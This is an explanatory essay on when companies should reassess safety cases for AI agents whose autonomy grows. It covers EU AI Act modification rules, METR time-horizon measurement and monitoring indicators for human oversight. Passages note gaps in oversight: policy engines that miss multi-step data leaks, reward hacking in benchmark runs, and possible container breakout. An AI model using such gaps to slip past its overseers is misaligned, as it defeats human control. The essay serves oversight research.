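Some of the autonomy that better models make possible comes through deliberate design changes, which would trigger a reassessment under a rule tied to settings. In the sensor-data system, for example, each subagent works in chains of only three or four steps because the company's engineers don't trust current models over longer ones. If models improve, the engineers may well want longer chains, and they would have to change the design to get them.

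The scale is less reliable at distinguishing A3 from A4. At A3, an agent may act without prior approval if people can reverse its actions or otherwise limit the harm. A3 then differs from A4 only in how people supervise the agent. At A3 they supervise the work as it happens, which the paper calls "eyes on," while at A4 they set goals and constraints and wait for exceptions. Whether an agent is at A3 therefore depends partly on what its supervisors do.

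The maintenance agent would probably get an A3 rating because maintainers supervise it and can reverse most code changes before a release. After the upgrade, they see its work every 60 actions, find little wrong with it, and may start reading only the final summary instead of the steps. If so, they are treating it as an A4 agent while the company's register still lists it as A3. This change happens without anyone authorizing it or breaking a rule that the register could have recorded.

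### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

Under the engineering practice of change control, someone approves a product as described, and any significant departure from that description needs a new approval. EU product safety law has long worked this way, and the EU's AI Act applies the idea to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Before such a system goes on the market or into use, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

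*Article 3* of the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. The modified system then legally counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. But Schnurr explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that general EU guidance on product rules lets companies keep earlier tests and documents for the parts that a modification doesn't affect.

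The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, but in August the definition in *Article 3* still began with a change that the initial assessment had not foreseen or planned. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the high-risk rules will take effect on December 2, 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

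The Commission must also issue guidelines on substantial modification under *Article 96*. In May 2026 it published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), but those help companies decide whether a system is high-risk. The guidance on modifications had not yet been published when Schnurr wrote in June.

Schnurr considers whether a new model is a substantial modification, using the example of a hiring system whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, significantly affecting the system's accuracy. This depends largely on what the vendor wrote in the initial assessment. If it anticipated the update, the vendor may not need a new assessment. Providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the first assessment, since a broad one leaves more room for later changes.

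The Act's definition is better than a plain list of settings in one respect, because it covers the effect of a change. An upgrade that undermines human oversight can count even if every permission stays the same. But the effect must come from a change to the system.

The upgrade most likely has no legal consequences for the maintenance agent, because maintaining ordinary business software isn't among the Act's high-risk areas, which include employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The definition would matter only in a more serious case. Suppose the company operates an electricity grid, the agent maintains software on which the grid's safety depends, and this makes the agent high-risk. Suppose also that the company built the agent for its own use, which would make the company the provider.

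If the company's conformity assessment described only the old model, and argued that human oversight was adequate because a maintainer saw the work every 20 actions, there is a good case that the replacement is a substantial modification. The company hadn't planned for it, and it removes part of the argument for compliance. If the assessment had provided for "successor models from the same supplier," the company could say that it had foreseen the change, even though the interval between reviews would have tripled just the same.

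A tighter assessment could close that gap. Schnurr notes that when a system keeps learning in use, the Act lets its provider plan for changes in performance, but that changes beyond the limits in the risk assessment could create new risks. The grid company could similarly allow successor models only while a maintainer sees the work at least every 30 actions. That clause would be sensible, but it would make reassessment depend on how the agent behaves, which departs somewhat from the view that settings are enough.

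Suppose the company keeps the same model, but the maintainers get used to giving the agent bigger jobs. It is hard to identify any change to the system in this case. The Act might still apply if the jobs went beyond the agent's intended purpose, but it defines that purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the purpose given there is "software maintenance," it covers both replacing one component and moving a whole service to a new framework.

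### Listing the model version as a setting

Defenders of the settings view can answer much of this well by adding the model version to the list of settings. An upgrade then counts as a change of settings, even if the permissions stay the same. Feng and colleagues' certificates already work this way. Schnurr similarly suggests that official guidance should cover changes to the model alongside changes to tools, safeguards and human oversight.

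A company has little reason not to reassess when settings change. It takes one line in a register, and with a pinned model it gives the company a chance to test the new version before anyone relies on it. If one of the maintenance company's engineers had picked the new model, this rule would have led someone to look at the premise about 20 actions before it became false.

The rule works less well if the company doesn't control when the model changes. A moving alias can put a new model behind an old name, as described earlier. Schnurr also describes providers testing updated models in products already on the market by sending randomly chosen users to the new version. Some providers ask users to opt in first. If a provider doesn't, two maintainers could use the same product at the same time and get different models, even though the company's register has only one entry for it.

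Changes to models other than the agent's own can also matter. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses a system that estimates the risk of surgery and passes its scores to separate systems that advise on anesthesia and detect when patients are getting worse. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it in a routine update that its change plan covers. The system that detects when patients are getting worse may then perform less well, even though nobody has changed it, because the new scores are unlike those its makers tested it on. The maintenance company could have the same problem if another supplier updated the model that sorts incoming bug reports for its agent.

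Listing every such model solves this but triggers many more reassessments. Suppose the agent uses one model for the main work, a cheaper one for subagents and a third to screen its commands, and each gets a new version every two months. The company would have to do 18 reassessments a year, and most would probably turn up nothing of interest.

A version number also gives almost no information about what has changed. A new model that asks for help twice as often produces the same entry in the register as one that hardly asks. To decide which of the 18 alarms deserves a full reassessment, the company would have to test each model or watch it at work. The version change is a useful prompt for those checks but can't replace them.

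To reduce the number of alarms, Schnurr proposes exempting routine updates and perhaps checking periodically whether a series of small ones has added up to a substantial change. That seems reasonable, though the checks would add work, and Schnurr's paper had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which update their products constantly. The proposal would help with a model that improves a little every month, but not with autonomy that grows between model releases as people hand over larger jobs, because there would be no updates to add up.

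The company can go back to its cap and make the job size or the number of unattended actions a setting as well. This is the most effective version of the view, but it would often interrupt the agent unnecessarily. With the stronger model from the earlier table, which has a 1% chance of contact per action, a cap of 20 actions would end about four stretches in five. With the original model, it would have ended a little over one in three. Most of the time, the company would be stopping its better agent when the agent had no question, no test had failed and no one had objected. The maintainers would probably soon ask for a higher cap. Raising it would change a setting, so the company would have to reassess before the agent worked any longer alone.

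## The case for reassessing when measured capability rises

A capability test can show how much a model has changed, which you can't tell from the version number alone. If the maintenance company had tested the replacement model before using it, it might have learned that the model could finish much longer jobs than its predecessor and redone the oversight part of its safety case in time.

This early warning is the main reason to use capability as the trigger. It depends on capability setting an upper limit on realized autonomy. A weak agent can run for hours without a person, for instance by repeating a mistake that no test catches, but people won't keep giving it day-long jobs that it never finishes. If the company knows the job size above which a model nearly always fails, it also knows roughly how much unattended work people will come to trust the model with.

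The trigger could also let the company with three models and 18 updates a year ignore any update that left the scores roughly unchanged. If the company always used the newest main model and reassessed only when the length of task that model could finish had doubled, it would reassess about three times a year at the rate of progress METR reported in November 2026.

### How METR measures a time horizon

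METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human expert working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how task length is estimated. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to unusually slow attempts than an ordinary average would.

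METR then runs the model on each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success p to the human time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and β is how much this falls each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon, the task length at which success and failure are equally likely, is 2^(α/β). For example, a model with a ten-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would succeed on about 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks.

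These percentages are averages over very different tasks. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose jobs resemble the tasks the model always completed would see a far more autonomous agent than a company whose jobs resemble the tasks it always failed.

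METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, so one model might run in Claude Code and another in OpenAI's Codex. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it means METR's trend isn't a strict test of what happens when a better model goes into unchanged software. The choice of scaffold affects scores. When METR compared its old evaluation software with the system that replaced it in January 2026, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse in the new one on the same tasks.

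### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, the best models were solving so many of METR's tasks that METR had trouble telling the models apart. The table shows how the uncertainty grew. The first four rows come from METR's January estimates, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
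| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The top of the range for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom. At the pace METR reported in November, models take about 13 months to improve that much. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

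The tests also couldn't always measure how capable a strong model was. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tried to find an upper limit on its abilities by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR couldn't establish a limit. METR still judged Mythos 5 unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

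METR published a new set of tasks on November 20, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used it to test public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase a year.

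The work-week figure is approximate because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Even measured times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon would become about 17 or 92 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

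The models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff scored the results. None of the designs was good enough, although Faisal reported that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were only a few such tasks, so they give little idea of how fast models' judgment is improving.

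The maintenance agent also needs judgment to decide whether a bug report is worth acting on and whether to ask a maintainer about a doubtful change. If a new model got much better at writing code that passes tests but no better at these decisions, its time horizon could still rise sharply. The agent would also work longer between human contacts, because failed tests would bring in a maintainer less often. This is a good reason to reassess, but the company couldn't tell from the time horizon alone what had gone wrong.

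### What a doubling is worth

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 26 models and 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve.

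The curve was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needed a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted results on held-out tasks better than a refined version of METR's method did on all 12 measures used.

Their paper doesn't challenge the exponential growth in METR's data. It also found that its ability estimates, after rescaling, were almost identical to the horizons from METR's method. So METR's numbers may track general ability well even where they are a poor guide to the length of task a model can do.

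This matters to a company that wants to reassess at every doubling. Today's best models are far past the flat part of the curve, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow a straight line. One doubling might reflect a small improvement and the next a large one. A company could avoid some of the problem by setting its threshold on estimated ability instead of the time horizon, but that number would be harder to interpret for the people who have to act on it.

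The published number can also change when the model doesn't. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes in January 2026, mainly because METR had changed its tasks. A company that reassesses its agents whenever that number rises by 50% would have reassessed an agent whose model hadn't changed. To avoid this, it would need to compare the old and new models on the same version of the test.

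### Autonomy as a capability boundary

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, went further and defined an agent's autonomy by what it can do. Its autonomy level is the highest task complexity k at which its success rate, SR(k), reaches a chosen threshold:

autonomy level = max { k : SR(k) ≥ threshold }

Complexity here is the number of meaningful steps in a task. Changing the colors of a slide deck is one step, however many clicks it takes. Wang and colleagues preferred this measure to human working time because the latter also depends on how skilled the people were. If the threshold were 80%, an agent that succeeded on 80% of six-step tasks and 60% of seven-step tasks would be at level 6.

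To measure this, the researchers collected records of agents working on 43 benchmarks. An automated procedure divided each record into steps and groups of steps, and marked which ones succeeded. To check the scale, the researchers had a language model compare pairs of tasks from neighboring levels. It rated the task from the higher level as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons.

Even in software engineering, where agents did best, success fell sharply as tasks became more complex. Most other fields had few tasks above level 6, so the data give little evidence of how far agents could go there. Agents were best at self-contained work and weaker at finding information or coordinating with others, particularly on simpler tasks. On the few coding benchmarks that allowed a fair comparison, both the model and the scaffold affected performance, with OpenHands doing better than SWE-agent, mainly on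 tasks of medium complexity.

The formula can give a misleadingly high level if success doesn't fall steadily with complexity. An agent that succeeds on 85% of eight-step tasks but only 60% of three-step ones would still be at level 8. A company that relied on the level alone might leave the agent unattended on simple tasks that it often gets wrong.

Wang and colleagues use the measure to decide how to divide work. In their example, a user wants an agent to implement a reinforcement learning algorithm with at least 80% reliability. The records suggest the agent would fall short on the whole task, so the system recommends splitting it into simpler parts. The maintenance company could use the measure to anticipate the opposite change. If a new model could reliably do a whole task that maintainers used to split into five parts, the company could expect them to stop splitting it, and the reviews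 between the parts would disappear.

### Capability thresholds for developers

Some AI developers already use capability to decide when they need to reassess safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in effect since July 2026. Under that version, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI's automation of research must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to something like extra computing power.

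Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it, based on the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A capability threshold can therefore be hard to apply even for people with unusual access, and outsiders may have no way to check the result.

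OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The framework covers small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, as well as major changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests to check whether a model is approaching a "critical capability level." If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it.

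The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to update their risk report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think their argument for acceptable risk no longer holds. Such reasons include material changes in a model's capabilities, whether from further training, new tools or more computing power during use, and material changes in how people use the model. Developers also agree to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

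None of this requires anything of the maintenance company, which only deploys a model. The thresholds in the three companies' policies concern much larger dangers than a bad software release. A new model could triple how long the maintenance agent works unattended without getting any closer to a threshold for biological weapons. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and assign people to oversee them, among other duties. But a higher test score doesn't trigger those duties, and the maintenance agent most likely isn't high-risk.

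If the developer publishes its test results alongside a new model, the company still gets a warning that it couldn't have produced itself. It then has to work out what the results mean for its own agent.

### From a general score to one workplace

A ten-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR says explicitly that it does not mean an agent can work alone for ten hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a ten-hour task might take an agent two hours, during which it might ask a dozen questions or none. The differences between Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra showed that two models can be about equally good at the work but ask questions at very different rates.

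An agent can also work alone for a long time without having a long time horizon, because METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split into independent parts. METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems in a row, for example, as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If a maintainer gives the agent a list of 200 outdated components to replace, each of which would take a person half an hour, the agent might work all weekend without human involvement, even though no single item is difficult. The company's premise would then be badly wrong, and a test of time horizons wouldn't reveal that.

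METR's evaluations also typically take at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't evaluate every model. Its list of recent models without a time horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A company that uses one of Google's "latest" aliases gets two weeks' notice of each new model, so it might be running the model before METR has scored it. A developer can give evaluators earlier access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.2. On September 23, METR recorded its conclusion that this model was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" (METR, 2026), but it didn't publish that conclusion until November 9, almost seven weeks later.

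A general score may also be a poor guide to performance in a particular workplace. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Naam estimated that the real work models completed 80% of the time was about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. The estimates based on METR's chart were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

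The exact ratios depend on how Naam converted scores from another benchmark into time horizons, and the companies' work differs from METR's tasks in other ways besides messiness. But the choice of conversion alone can't easily explain a gap this large. A company that relied on METR's scale would probably greatly overestimate how large a job its agent could handle.

How well a score transfers also depends on the kind of work. Software maintenance is close to what benchmarks cover best, but legal work accounted for only 0.3% of the benchmark examples that Wang and colleagues matched to fields of work. A law firm could reassess its agent after every rise in a coding score and learn little about how the agent handles contracts.

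Even when the score is relevant, a company may reassess too early, because people often take months to give a model all the work it can do. Suppose the company reassesses on the day the new model arrives, while maintainers are still giving it small jobs. It may find that someone still sees the work about every 20 actions and leave the safety case alone. Six months later, the maintainers may be giving the same model much larger jobs, but its capability hasn't changed, so nothing triggers another reassessment. On the first day, the company could ask what the model would make possible, as well as checking whether the premise still holds.

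### Testing a model on the company's own jobs

Instead of relying on METR, the company could keep a set of, say, 50 past maintenance jobs and run each new model on them, in a copy of its code and with its own scaffold, prompt and permissions. This would answer the objection about METR's choice of scaffold, because only the model would change between tests. The test could take an afternoon instead of weeks, and the company could repeat it regularly to detect when the model behind a name has changed.

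*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar test, in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capability. Someone who looked only at the index could easily have expected them to do better.

The maintenance company could use such a test to learn which jobs the new model can finish and which it still fails. If the company included jobs larger than any it currently gives the agent, it could also see how far the maintainers might extend the agent's work. New jobs would usually be more informative than extra runs of old ones. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would have expected if the runs were independent.

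The test would be much less informative about rare mistakes. If the agent did nothing destructive in 50 independent jobs, the true rate of destructive jobs could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company that runs 1,000 jobs a year would have about 60 destructive ones.

The test also couldn't show how the maintainers would react. The company could have an engineer or another model answer the agent's questions during the test and count the actions between questions, which would give a first estimate of how long the agent would now run unattended. But real maintainers may interrupt more at first because they don't trust the new model, then less as they get used to it, and they decide how large the next job will be. The company can learn from the test that a 60-action stretch is likely, but only the logs will show whether maintainers still look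 at the work when it reaches them.

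## The case for reassessing when observed behavior changes

The assumption that a maintainer sees the agent's work about every 20 actions could become false if the agent gets a new model or if maintainers start giving it bigger jobs. A register of settings may not reveal the first change, and neither a register nor a capability test would reveal the second. The agent's logs would show the effect of either change because they record how often a maintainer sees the work.

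If the reasoning in a safety case is sound, the argument holds for as long as its premises stay true, whatever has changed in the software. The company could therefore monitor the premises directly, rather than version numbers or test scores, and redo part of the argument when a premise fails, without first finding the cause. Of the 18 model updates a year described earlier, it would reassess only after those that made a premise false, and it would know where in the argument to start.

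Reassessing when observed behavior changes works only for premises about things that happen often enough to measure. Suppose another premise of the safety case is that the model couldn't break out of its container if it tried. The company can't confirm that from logs in which the agent never tries, so it would still need a capability test.

### Autonomy as a joint product

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 study that the autonomy agents exercise in practice is "co-constructed by the model ..." The model determines when the agent pauses for input, and the product's defaults determine which actions need approval. Users give the agent more autonomy as experience builds their trust, approving fewer actions one by one and instead stepping in when something goes wrong.

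A test before release covers the model and sometimes the product, but it can't cover users' habits, which form over months of work with the agent. Anthropic concludes that such tests can't fully describe how an agent will behave and urges developers to invest in monitoring after release.

In the earlier example, the stronger model averaged 100 actions between contacts with maintainers who interrupted on 0.2% of actions. A more cautious team that interrupted on 4.2% of actions would keep the average at 20. With the same model and settings, the premise would hold only for the more cautious team, and a test of the model alone couldn't predict that.

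Anthropic's argument shows that tests before release are incomplete, not that a company can skip them. Anthropic itself says that neither capability tests nor its own measurements give the whole picture. The argument also doesn't establish how much each of the three factors contributes, but a company can reassess when an agent's behavior changes without knowing this.

The maintenance company is also better placed to run the trigger than the model's developer, Anthropic, because it can see which of its agent's requests belong to the same session and whether a person reviews the work afterwards. Anthropic can't see that review and has no reliable way to group a customer's separate requests into sessions.

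### From fixed categories to measured movement

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, make a broader case against governing AI by fixed categories alone, such as risk tiers or levels of autonomy. They propose recording where a system stands on three continuous dimensions, and in which direction it is moving:

- Decision authority is the division of decision-making power between people and the system.
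- Process autonomy is how far the system runs without a person intervening or supervising.
- Accountability is how people and systems share responsibility for the outcome.

One of the paper's examples is credit scoring. Lenders classed some algorithms as decision support. Human reviewers deferred to them more and more, until the algorithms were in effect making the decisions, but the classification stayed the same.

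Engin and Hand would keep categories but define them by thresholds on the dimensions, as doctors define "overweight" and "obese" by thresholds on body mass index. One threshold they suggest is the point at which people can no longer check every output by hand and have to rely on samples or statistics. If the maintainers can check 300 actions a day and the agent takes 250, they can check everything. If a new model takes 900, at least two-thirds go unchecked. The company has moved from verifying the work to delegating it, even if no one decided to make that change.

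The number of contacts per 100 actions measures process autonomy fairly directly, but decision authority needs a proxy, such as the share of the agent's proposals that maintainers accept unchanged. A high share could mean either that the proposals are good or that maintainers read them carelessly. Engin and Hand also warn against changing the thresholds too often, because people then can't tell what the rules are.

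Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, make a similar criticism of policy engines, the software that checks an agent's actions against its permissions. They say that such an engine evaluates each action as a "stateless tuple," without considering what the agent did before. A single transfer of $4,800 may be normal, while five in a row to the same destination may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives another example: an agent gathers customer data, saves it to a working file and sends an email that includes the raw data. A check of each step on its own would probably approve all three, though together they leak the data.

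Marín and Chaudhary designed a system called RiskGate to add the missing memory. It allows an action x only if

S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε

S(x) is an estimate of the agent's capacity to act correctly, and ε is a safety margin. B(x) is an estimated upper bound on the risk not visible from the action alone. It adds drift in the agent's recent behavior, any unequal treatment of different groups of people, and risk that only a sequence of actions reveals.

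To estimate drift, RiskGate compares recent behavior with a reference period, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the recent share of each kind of action and qᵢ is its share in the reference period. D is zero when the two sets of shares match. Suppose that when the company approved the maintenance agent, 50% of its actions were reads, 30% were edits and 20% were tests, and that the shares are now 40%, 50% and 10%. D is then about 0.10.

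That number shows that something has changed, but not whether a premise is false. If the new model used its tools in the same proportions as the old one but contacted a maintainer a third as often, a measure of drift in tool use would stay at zero even though the company's premise was now false. The company would need to count the contacts directly.

RiskGate is so far a theory with a working software library, and Marín and Chaudhary leave quantitative testing to later work. They present it as an addition to policy engines rather than a replacement. Their criticism doesn't apply to every setting. For example, a scaffold that halts the agent after 20 actions has to count them, so its decision to halt is already based on more than a single action.

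### Indicators from automated vehicles

Makers of automated vehicles already have a method for checking premises against measurements. UL 4600 is a safety standard for products that operate without human intervention, such as self-driving cars. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it prescribes topics that a safety case must address. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case are still true once the vehicle is on the road.

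Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, and Aaron Kane tightened the definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). They define an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A camera's 1% miss rate isn't an indicator until the safety case establishes how many misses the rest of the car can tolerate. How smoothly the car takes corners may matter to passengers, but it isn't a safety indicator if no safety claim depends on it.

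Koopman and Kane distinguish an indicator from a monitor that shuts the vehicle down. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometers. A single incident may be the one it allows, and engineers can tell only by looking at the whole fleet. When an indicator crosses its threshold, they need to revise the safety argument, but the car may need no immediate action.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within bounds. They also describe how the UL 4600 standard separates lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. For the maintenance company, a bad release that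 reaches customers is a lagging indicator, and a fall in contacts is a leading one.

Vehicle engineers often count how often a human driver has to take over, and they want that number to be low. The maintenance agent's safety case relies on people seeing its work, so a low number of contacts can be a warning sign. The company therefore needs to check which safety claim an indicator relates to before copying it from another industry.

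Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, explain how a premise of a safety case can fail while everything seems to be going well. Their example is an aircraft that uses a neural network to steer itself along a runway. A safeguard switches the network off when the network's estimates of the aircraft's position go wrong. To clear runways faster, the operator lets the safeguard react later than the safety case specifies.

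In one illustrative example, the safeguard failed in 8 of 32 flight tests before approval. After approval, it failed to meet its original requirement in 4 of 10 operations. The estimated chance that an aircraft leaves the side of the runway rose by about half but stayed in the approved risk category. The operator then allowed larger deviations from the centerline and later emergency braking, which raised the chance to about 15 times its original level, above the approved limit. This could happen before any aircraft had left a runway. Safety engineers call this practical drift.

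Denney and Pai keep measuring the safeguard against its original requirement after the operator relaxes that requirement. The maintenance company should likewise keep its original definition of a contact. If it began counting automatic status emails as contacts, the indicator would stay within bounds even though the premise was false.

### Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI

In 2015, Denney, Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* that engineers manage safety actively throughout a system's life. They used an example from aviation. In a dynamic safety case, engineers connect monitoring to the safety argument, so that a measurement can lead to a change in the part of the argument it affects.

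Interest in safety cases for the most advanced AI models grew from 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them part of its research program, according to Feakins and colleagues. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats a safety case as an ongoing process whose assumptions developers must keep revisiting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a system that Cârlan and colleagues proposed for managing this process. The system links claims to live measurements, including safety performance indicators, and partly automates revisions to the case. They demonstrated it on a safety case related to cyberattacks.

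*A Structured Approach* also offers a template for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U." A developer supports the claim by following a formal procedure for the change, showing that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, and keeping indicators within limits declared in advance.

The maintenance company's upgrade could easily pass the first two checks, since an engineer could follow the procedure and the new model breaks fewer tests. Only the third check would show that maintainers now see the work every 60 actions. Comparing versions shows whether the agent has become worse, but an improvement can also invalidate the old argument.

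A company may also want to know how far to trust a claim before its indicator crosses a threshold. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. If r observations support the claim and s contradict it, then

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

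W determines how fast uncertainty shrinks and is usually 2. With W = 2, eighteen observations in favor and none against give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1.

Ordinary counting responds slowly to a bad week. After 98 good weeks, the standard estimate of the chance that the next week will be good is 99%, and one bad week lowers it only to 98%. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty that moves belief to disbelief as soon as a violation occurs, while confidence returns only gradually. They demonstrated the method in a simulation of a car that detects traffic cones. It suits a safety case better than an average because two good years shouldn't lead a company to overlook the week in which a premise failed.

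AI developers' own commitments are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews one framework under which the developer may update its safety cases if monitoring after release makes this necessary. The reviewers ask for more detail about what would require an update. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds a similar gap in research, since most work on monitoring agents describes local safeguards without connecting them to requirements and documents that an auditor could use. The dynamic safety case is therefore a well-developed idea, but there is little published evidence that it is routinely used for AI agents.

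### A trigger for the maintenance agent

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends that safety arguments for agents track changes in delegated authority, changes in assumptions, and events that invalidate the argument. The maintenance company could do this with five indicators. The thresholds below are illustrative, and another company would have to derive its own from its safety case.

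| Premise | Indicator | Threshold | What happens when it is crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maintainer sees the work about every 20 actions. | Contacts per 100 actions, over the last 2,000 actions | Fewer than 4 | The scaffold halts the agent every 25 actions until the company has redone the oversight argument. |
| Even unusually long stretches are short enough to undo. | The length that only the longest 0.1% of stretches exceed | More than 150 actions | A maintainer reviews those stretches in full, and the company sets a cap while it reassesses. |
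| Each job is small enough for one maintainer to check before release. | Hours a person would need for the job, estimated before the agent starts | More than 8 hours | The maintainer splits the job. A third such job in a month prompts a reassessment. |
| A maintainer reviews actions that nobody can undo. | Share of irreversible actions taken without review, per month | Above 2%, or more than three actions | The scaffold requires approval for that kind of action, and the company finds out why nobody reviewed it. |
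| The agent doesn't use access that the safety case left out. | First use of a dormant permission, one unused since approval | One attempt | The scaffold holds the action for a maintainer, and the company adds that access to the safety case. |

The first threshold should depend on how many mistaken actions a maintainer can catch and undo. Suppose trials before approval show that the limit is 25 actions. The lowest acceptable rate would then be one contact every 25 actions, or four per 100. The new model makes contact once every 60 actions, or about 1.7 times per 100, which is below the threshold.

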